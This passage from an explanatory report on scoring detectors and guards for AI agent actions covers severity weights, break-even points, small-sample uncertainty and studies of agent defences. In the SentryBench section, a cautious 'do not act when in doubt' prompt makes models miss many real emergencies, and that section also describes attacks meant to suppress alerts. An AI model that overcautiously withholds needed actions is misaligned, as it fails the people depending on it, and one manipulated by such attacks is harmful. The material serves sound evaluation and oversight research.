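| Highly specific | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Flag-all | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Flag-none | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The ordinary Brier score ranks the highly specific test first and flagging no one second. The figures are consistent with the specific test missing half of all cases and wrongly flagging 5% of healthy patients. The highly sensitive test makes nearly three times as many errors, most of them false alarms. But at thresholds of 5% and 10%, where a missed case is 19 and 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the sensitive test has the higher net benefit, and it also does better on the restricted Brier score.

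The restricted score takes little extra work to compute. For a range from a to b, the evaluator changes every prediction below a to a and every prediction above b to b, then computes the Brier score as usual. The evaluator repeats this with the true outcomes in place of the predictions, subtracts the second score from the first, and divides the result by b − a. With a range from 5% to 20%, predictions of 1% and 4% both become 5%, because they would lead to the same decision at every threshold in the range.

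Flores and colleagues also tested four models of breast cancer risk. Recommended thresholds for preventive treatment with tamoxifen range from 1.66% to 3%, and one model had a training setting adjusted for a 2% threshold. Its ordinary Brier score was by far the worst, at 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the others. When scored only on thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, it was the best, at 0.000545 compared with 0.000662. The published table omits treating everyone and treating no one, so it doesn't show whether any model was better than using none.

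Restricting the range answers the objection about implausible thresholds, but the evaluator still has to choose weights within it. Suppose an irreversible miss is as bad as 100 to 1,000 needless reviews, and detector B is better when that ratio is above about 163. Spreading the weight evenly over the cost proportion, as the restricted Brier score does, puts 57% of it on ratios where B is better. Spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the ratio, as log loss does, puts 79% there, and spreading it evenly over the ratio itself puts 93% there. An evaluator who reports an average should therefore state the range, the weights and the unit over which the weights are defined.

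The restricted Brier score also counts every miss alike, so it favours A whatever range of cost ratios is used, as unweighted net benefit does. To include severity, the evaluator has to weight each tier separately.

### The break-even weight

When two detectors are close enough for the weights to matter, it is often simpler to report the weight at which their order changes. Let K be the weight of an irreversible miss. With the other weights unchanged, detector A's total cost is 700 + 3K, and detector B's stays at 1,190 because it misses no irreversible cases. They are equal when:

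700 + 3K = 1,190, so K = 490/3, or about 163

B is better above this value and A is better below it. A reader who disagrees with the weight of 1,000 can see whether a different weight would change the choice. Someone who would accept 500 needless reviews to save a record should still choose B, while someone who would accept only 100 should choose A.

The break-even value of K depends on the other weights. With all three left open, B costs less than A when:

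3 × irreversible weight + 5 × serious weight > 700 + 8 × minor weight

The coefficients are the differences between the two detectors' error counts. If the weight of a minor miss stays at 5 and that of a serious miss rises from 50 to 100, the break-even K falls to 80. Once a serious miss is weighted at more than 148 reviews, B is better even if irreversible misses have zero weight, because it also misses fewer serious cases. The evaluator should therefore report the other weights beside the break-even figure.

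The cost of a false alarm can also change how the detectors rank. With severity weights of 5, 50 and 1,000, A has the lower cost only if each false alarm costs more than about 4.6 times the assumed amount. Holding an urgent payment could easily cost that much, but holding a draft probably wouldn't.

Prevalence also has a break-even value. If the error rates within each tier and the mix of tiers stay the same, B has the lower cost only when more than about 0.44% of proposed actions are harmful mispredictions. Below that, harmful mispredictions are too rare for B's less severe misses to offset its extra reviews. The example's prevalence of 2% is well above the threshold.

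### A benchmark with a single harm score

*SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) ranks defences for AI agents by a single number called harm. The agents handle simulated public-safety work, such as sending alerts, dispatching emergency responders and looking up citizens' records. Some scenarios contain attacks meant to suppress a real emergency or trigger an unwarranted action. Others contain no attack, only genuine emergencies or ambiguous reports.

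The study covers 840 episodes with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Each model runs with no defence, with a prompt that tells it not to act when in doubt, and with a "trust gate". The gate checks incoming text for signs of manipulation and sends consequential actions to a person if it finds any. The study defines harm as the average over all scenarios of two costs, one for failing to respond to an emergency and one for taking an unwarranted action.

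| Model and defence | Emergencies missed | Attacks that succeeded | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, none | 37.5% | 2.7% | 0.85 |
| Haiku, caution | 65.0% | 1.8% | 1.33 |
| Haiku, trust gate | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.66 |
| Sonnet, none | 44.4% | 3.7% | 1.00 |
| Sonnet, caution | 100.0% | 0.0% | 1.80 |
| Sonnet, trust gate | 44.4% | 3.7% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5, none | 62.5% | 0.0% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5, caution | 100.0% | 0.0% | 1.60 |
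| GPT-5, trust gate | 37.5% | 0.0% | 0.60 |

The paper doesn't state the two costs, but a reader can infer from its rounded figures that one of them is 9 units. The percentages for Haiku with no defence imply 15 missed emergencies and 3 successful attacks in 190 scenarios. At 9 units each, these give a harm value of 18 × 9/190 = 0.85. The same calculation, with 45 scenarios for the other two models, reproduces all nine harm values.

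If that is right, the harm score is the number of failures multiplied by a constant. Changing the constant from 9 to 2 or 900 would change every score but not their order. The cost of an unwarranted action never affects the result, because no agent took such an action on an ambiguous report and every successful attack suppressed a real emergency. These results therefore don't test the balance between missing an emergency and raising a false alert, which the benchmark was built to measure.

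The formula also has no penalty for sending an action to a person, so needless reviews don't affect the score. Yusuf and colleagues prove that the gate never holds an action if the incoming text matches none of its patterns and the agent hasn't asked for more of a citizen's record than it needs. But an ordinary emergency message might match a pattern by accident, and the results don't count needless reviews. This matters most for Sonnet, where harm is the same with the gate as with no defence. If reviews were penalised, even one needless review there would make the gate the worse choice, unless it brought some benefit that the harm score leaves out.

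The case against the cautious prompt is much stronger. It prevented one successful attack each for Haiku and Sonnet, but caused 11 more missed emergencies for Haiku and five more for Sonnet. The prompt would therefore reduce total harm only if a successful attack were more than 11 times as bad as a missed emergency for Haiku, or more than five times as bad for Sonnet. Such large ratios are implausible because each of these attacks worked by suppressing an emergency. For GPT-5, the prompt prevented no successful attacks and caused three more missed emergencies, so no positive weights would favour it.

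The harm values for GPT-5 also leave out one genuine emergency in each condition. The cloud provider's content filter blocked some prompts before they reached the model, including these emergencies, which Yusuf and colleagues report separately. Counting each at 9 units would raise all three harm values by 0.2 and keep their order. Yusuf and colleagues leave robustness curves for different cost ratios, and a panel to set the severity of each failure, to future work.

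### A reporting table for A and B

A report on A and B should include the raw counts as well as the weighted total, so that readers can apply their own weights. The first table below gives the counts for 10,000 proposed actions, followed by the total cost at three values of K. A K of 100 reflects only the operator's own loss on a record, while a K of 1,000 reflects the full loss, including the customer's.

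| | Detector A | Detector B | Flag-none | Flag-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor misses, of 160 | 30 (18.8%) | 38 (23.8%) | 160 (100%) | 0 |
| Serious misses, of 36 | 7 (19.4%) | 2 (5.6%) | 36 (100%) | 0 |
| Irreversible misses, of 4 | 3 (75%) | 0 | 4 (100%) | 0 |
| False alarms, of 9,800 | 200 (2.0%) | 900 (9.2%) | 0 | 9,800 (100%) |
| Total cost, K = 100 | 1,000 | 1,190 | 3,000 | 9,800 |
| Total cost, K = 300 | 1,600 | 1,190 | 3,800 | 9,800 |
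| Total cost, K = 1,000 | 3,700 | 1,190 | 6,600 | 9,800 |

The second table lists the assumptions behind those totals and the points at which the order of A and B changes.

| Assumption | Value used | B is better when |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | 1 needless review | Below about 4.6 |
| Weight of a minor miss | 5 | Below about 319 |
| Weight of a serious miss | 50 | At any value |
| Weight of an irreversible miss, K | 1,000 (plausible range 100 to 1,000) | Above about 163 |
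| Prevalence | 2% | Above about 0.44% |

Each row of the second table changes one assumption and leaves the others unchanged. With K at 1,000, for instance, the weight of a serious miss does not change the order.

An evaluator who has room for only one score can state the weights and the break-even point in the same sentence: "With misses weighted at 5, 50 and 1,000 needless reviews, detector B scores 0.119 reviews per action and detector A scores 0.370 (lower is better); A scores better if an irreversible miss is weighted at fewer than 163 reviews." The plausible range for that weight includes 163, so the evaluator shouldn't call B the better detector without stating the condition.

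These tables treat both operating points as fixed. If the detectors give graded scores, a developer who accepts K = 1,000 would lower A's threshold to catch more irreversible cases, so A's counts of 200 false alarms and three irreversible misses would no longer apply. In that case, the evaluator should report the counts by tier at several thresholds, or plot a cost curve for each detector using the severity weights. For each K, the evaluator should compare the detectors at the thresholds the developer would choose for that K, and should set those thresholds on separate data before scoring.

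## How far can a severity-weighted score be trusted on a small or artificial test set?

Detector A's total of 3,700 and detector B's total of 1,190 come from a test of 10,000 actions, but B's lead depends on only three of those actions, in which A let the agent destroy a record. Without them, A would be ahead by 490.

### How weights shrink the evidence

When some cases count for much more than others, a test set contains less information than its size suggests. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

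Effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

With equal weights, the effective sample size is the number of cases. For the 200 harmful mispredictions, the weights add up to 6,600 and their squares to 4,094,000, so the effective sample size is 6,600² / 4,094,000, or about 10.6. Severity-weighted recall measured on these 200 cases is roughly as uncertain as ordinary recall measured on 10 or 11 cases. The four irreversible cases cause most of this reduction. The other 196 have an effective sample size of about 72, but they contain no information about destroyed records.

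The formula uses only the weights, so it is a rough guide. For the irreversible tier, the counts are a better guide. B caught all four cases, but a detector that misses 53% of such cases in the long run would also do so 5% of the time, so B's true miss rate could be as high as 53% (the one-sided 95% limit). At that rate, B would miss about 2.1 irreversible cases in every 10,000 actions, and its cost would rise from 1,190 to about 3,300. A missed three of the four cases, but by the same kind of limit its true miss rate could be as low as 25%, which would make its cost about 1,700.

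The two detectors are unlikely to both be at their limits, so the evaluator should also compare them case by case. They disagreed on three irreversible cases, and B was right each time. If they were equally good at catching irreversible harm, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of B being right all three times, so this is only weak evidence for B.

### Why a bootstrap doesn't show the problem

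Evaluators often put error bars on a score using the bootstrap, which Margineantu and Dietterich (2000) applied to scores with unequal costs in *Bootstrap Methods for the Cost-Sensitive Evaluation of Classifiers*. The evaluator draws 10,000 actions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After thousands of rounds, the error bars span the middle 95% of the recalculated scores.

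B has no irreversible misses in the test set, so no bootstrap sample can contain one. Its interval runs from about 1,030 to 1,350, well below 3,300. A's runs from about 700 to 7,700, because a sample can contain anywhere from zero to about seven copies of its irreversible misses. B's score therefore looks much more precise than A's, although the evidence on irreversible harm comes from the same four cases for both.

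*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such intervals on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions. Intervals from the bootstrap and from the usual normal approximation both contained the true accuracy less often than they should. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and describes the exact Clopper–Pearson interval as safe but wider than necessary. The table applies each method to the irreversible tier.

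| 95% interval for the true miss rate | A (missed 3 of 4) | B (missed 0 of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 33% to 117% | 0% to 0% |
| Bootstrap of the four cases | 25% to 100% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 30% to 95% | 0% to 49% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 19% to 99% | 0% to 60% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 28% to 95% | 0.5% to 52% |

(These intervals are two-sided, so the exact upper limit for B is 60% and not 53%.)

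Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, explain the bootstrap's failure in Bayesian terms. For yes-or-no outcomes, the bootstrap amounts to starting with no prior information, and the calculation breaks down when a model has caught every case or none. They suggest a flat prior, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary catch and one imaginary miss. B's estimated miss rate for irreversible cases then becomes 1/6 and A's becomes 2/3, so their expected costs are about 1,857 and 3,367. B still has the lower cost, but its lead shrinks from 2,510 to 1,510. With only four real cases, the two imaginary ones affect the result a lot, so the evaluator should report the prior along with the result.

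These intervals all assume that the cases are independent. Bowyer and colleagues show that the intervals become less reliable when several questions concern the same passage of text. Actions from the same run raise a similar problem, since Lin and colleagues found in their survey of agent uncertainty that errors at different steps of a run are correlated. If the four irreversible cases all came from one misunderstanding in a single run, they would be closer to one case than to four. If they were counted as one case, with one success, the one-sided upper limit on B's miss rate would be 95%.

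Pooling can also hide a weakness that appears in only part of the data. Lin and colleagues found that averaging over whole runs hid overconfidence at late steps. An evaluator should therefore report a separate interval for each severity tier alongside the weighted total.

### One wrong label

The intervals also assume that every label is correct. Suppose one of the 38 misses by B that the evaluator graded as minor had in fact destroyed a record. Correcting the label would add 995 units to B's cost and nearly double it. If an action labelled harmless had destroyed a record and B had let it run, the correction would add 1,000. (Had A let the same action run, both totals would rise and the gap between them would stay the same.)

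B leads by 2,510 units, and each label that confuses minor with irreversible harm is worth 995. Three such errors in B's favour among 10,000 labels would therefore be enough to put the wrong detector first. If every miss were weighted at 33, the same three errors would not affect the scores.

Errors like these are easy to make. When Waghmare and Sufi rated tools for reversibility, an AI assistant proposed "no effect" for a browser search tool, overlooking an option that writes the results to a file. The reviewer left two payment tools unrated because there was too little evidence of what they did.

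A second labeller can prevent most of the damage without rereading all 10,000 actions. It makes sense to check every case graded irreversible first, then every miss on a type of call that could destroy something, and finally a random sample of the supposedly harmless deletions and overwrites that a detector let through.

### Correcting for the mix of test cases

The obvious way to learn more about irreversible harm is to build more test cases of it. The test set then no longer resembles real use, but the evaluator can reweight the error rates to the frequencies expected in use, as with NIST's priors. The only change is that each severity tier needs its own miss rate:

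Expected cost per action = frequency of harmless actions × false-alarm rate + the sum over tiers of (frequency × miss rate × weight)

Suppose the evaluator builds 100 cases of irreversible harm and B misses 3. Only 4 in 10,000 of the office agent's actions would do irreversible harm, so a 3% miss rate adds 4 × 0.03 × 1,000 = 120 units to B's cost, for a total of 1,310. Adding the 3 misses directly would raise the total by 3,000 because it ignores how rare these actions are. The one-sided upper limit on the miss rate is now about 7.6%, and at that rate B's cost would be about 1,490, far below the upper limit of 3,300 from four cases.

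The frequencies can come from a different data set. Sadatsafavi and colleagues write net benefit with prevalence, sensitivity (recall) and specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate) as separate terms, so an analyst can add outside evidence about prevalence alone. Prevalence estimates from small samples can be badly wrong. In their heart-attack data, 8.6% of a random sample of 500 American patients died within 30 days, compared with 6.8% of all 23,034.

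Reweighting can't correct miss rates that are wrong within a tier. If the evaluator's invented deletions are easier to spot than real ones, perhaps because the file is called "only copy", B's 3% miss rate will be too low whatever frequency is assumed for that tier. Similarly, the false alarm rate will be too high if the harmless test actions look more suspicious than real ones. Some of the irreversible cases should come from real incidents or near misses, so that the evaluator can compare B's performance on real and invented cases.

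### How often are agents' actions irreversible?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best published estimate of how often AI agents take irreversible actions. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A tool call is the right unit for a cost per action. But Claude, Anthropic's own model, labelled the calls and could not distinguish real use from tests. The data also come from one company's customers, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

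Waghmare and Sufi put 21.5% of 536 tools in their irreversible class, which is 27 times Anthropic's share, but the two figures aren't comparable. Waghmare and Sufi count each tool once, however often agents use it, and they state that their figure isn't a measured rate of irreversible behaviour. An evaluator who used it as a frequency would greatly overstate the harm from irreversible misses.

The formula needs the share of actions that are both irreversible and wrongly forecast. Neither figure measures that, because most irreversible actions are intended and do no harm. Anthropic's figure can still be used to check the running example. If 0.8% of the office agent's actions were irreversible, it would take 80 such actions in every 10,000, and four irreversible mispredictions would mean that one in 20 of those 80 was a harmful mistake. An office could compare that rate with its own records.

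The frequencies also change over time. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tools that act on the outside world rose from 27% to 65% of agents' tool use in the 16 months to February 2026. Many of these actions are reversible file edits, so the share of irreversible actions may not have risen as fast. But AISI also found that the number of tool servers that could make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 in January 2026, and some of these payments may be irreversible. An evaluator should recalculate the score when the agent gets new tools.

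### A guard tested on 125 coding actions

A small study shows how strongly the mix of cases can affect a result. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) tested a guard that either lets a coding agent's action run or escalates it to a person. Turan alone labelled the 125 test actions, marking 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Letting an action run carries a penalty of 5 if it needed approval and 50 if it should have been blocked. Escalating an action that is safe or should be blocked carries a penalty of 1. With these penalties, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything.

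Turan notes that the result depends on the high cost of 50. It also depends on the test set, which he deliberately filled with hard cases. Two thirds of the actions were dangerous, so flag-all would beat flag-none, 73 units to 83, even if every miss cost only 1. The next table keeps Turan's costs and his ratio of the two kinds of danger, and changes only the share of dangerous actions.

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Flag-none, cost per action | Flag-all, cost per action |
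|---|---|---|
| 66.4% (the test set) | 14.48 | 0.58 |
| 4.5% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2% (as in the running example) | 0.44 | 0.99 |

When fewer than about 4.5% of actions are dangerous, letting everything run gives a lower weighted loss than escalating everything. It is still a poor policy if the guard can distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones at all. To find the best threshold for ordinary use, a developer would have to reweight the guard's error rates at each threshold.

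The labels are uncertain too. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 30% of the 125 actions dangerous, and the cautious one labelled 64% dangerous. The majority label matched Turan's own label 74% of the time. Simulated reviewers may disagree more or less than real ones, but disagreement can't be measured at all from a single person's labels.

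### How a developer could game the score

Whoever designs a severity-weighted score has a lot of freedom, and could make detector A win without changing the detector. There are three simple ways to do this in the running example.

| Change | A's cost | B's cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,700 | 1,190 |
| Leave out the four irreversible cases as "unrepresentative" | 700 | 1,190 |
| Grade them as serious, because a backup usually exists | 850 | 1,190 |
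| Set the weight of an irreversible miss at 150 | 1,150 | 1,190 |

An honest evaluator might make any of these changes for plausible reasons. They become a problem when the evaluator already knows which detector will benefit.

Repeated testing can have the same effect without bad intent. A detector that catches irreversible harm only half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four cases. If a developer tries 20 independent versions, the chance that at least one catches all four is about 72%. If the developer published only that version's score, readers could mistake a lucky result for a better detector.

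The remedy is to decide and record these choices before any detector runs: where the test cases come from, how to grade their severity, which weights and range to use, and how many detectors and thresholds to compare. The people who grade the cases should not see which ones each detector flagged. Turan did part of this by reporting a single cost matrix and using it for every run "rather than tuning it". Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that they did not register their analysis in advance, but they kept their reviewer's ratings as first recorded instead of editing them after later experiments.

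Publishing the weights early also lets developers build for them, as NIST's entrants did, which is desirable if the weights reflect the real harm. The test cases should stay private, since a developer who has seen the four irreversible cases could write a rule for each. If evaluators find a mistake in a label or weight after seeing the results, they should publish the score both before and after the correction.

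### Is it worth collecting more data?

More irreversible cases would narrow the intervals, but building and labelling them takes staff time. Value-of-information analysis, a method from decision theory, estimates whether further testing is worth the effort. Under this method, uncertainty matters only to the extent that it might lead someone to choose the wrong policy.

*Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2022) examines a model that predicts death after a heart attack. Doctors would give more aggressive treatment to patients with a risk of at least 2%. In a sample of 500 patients, using the model had a net benefit of 0.0692, compared with 0.0672 for treating everyone aggressively. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.0050 to 0.0055, so the result would be inconclusive under a conventional analysis. But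 doctors still have to decide whom to treat aggressively, and on this evidence using the model is the better choice.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues then estimated how much net benefit that choice might lose. They drew 10,000 bootstrap samples and treated each as a possible truth. The model was best in 75.9% of them, and treating everyone was best in the rest. There, a doctor who knew the truth would switch to treating everyone and gain some net benefit. Averaged over all the samples, the gain was 0.0005, which they call the expected value of perfect information. With 800,000 heart attacks a year in the United States, that is equivalent to correctly identifying 400 more patients who would otherwise die, or avoiding 19,600 unnecessary treatments.

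No real study gives perfect information, so the 2024 paper calculates the expected gain from a study of a given size. In a similar sample of 500 patients, perfect information would be worth 0.00125, and a study of 1,000 more patients would provide 0.00101 of that. Beyond about 4,000 patients, more data added little. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, more data had no value, because no plausible result would have changed the decision.

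The rise from 0.0005 to 0.00125 probably comes from the flat prior that the later paper used. Only 2 of the 43 patients who died had a predicted risk below 2%. Adding one imaginary patient to those two, as the flat prior does, cuts the model's expected advantage over treating everyone from 0.0020 to about 0.0002, so the choice between them becomes much closer. The uncertainty calculation can therefore itself depend on a handful of cases. The 2022 paper gives a similar warning about a 1% threshold, where the estimated value of information at first rose as the sample grew. Only 13% of patients in the original validation sample had a predicted risk below that threshold, and none of them had died.

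The method also works for detectors A and B. Suppose that only their miss rates for irreversible harm are unknown, and that these rates have independent flat priors. The table gives the results per 10,000 actions, measured in needless reviews.

| Weight of an irreversible miss | Expected advantage of B | Chance that B is really cheaper | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,510 | 94% | 30 |
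| 300 | 110 | 68% | 67 |

Extra test data are worth more at the lower weight because the choice between the detectors is closer, even though each lost record counts for less. At a weight of 300, testing both detectors on four more irreversible cases would be worth about 30 of the 67 units.

In medicine, Sadatsafavi and colleagues can't compare such a gain directly with a study's budget, because they measure net benefit in patients rather than money. Here the unit is a needless review, which converts easily to staff time. If the agent takes a million actions a year and a review lasts three minutes, a gain of 30 units per 10,000 actions equals 3,000 reviews, or 150 hours of staff time, a year. Building the four extra cases is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. If the agent takes only 10,000 actions a year, the gain is an hour and a half, and the office would do better to install B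 and spend the time on its backups.
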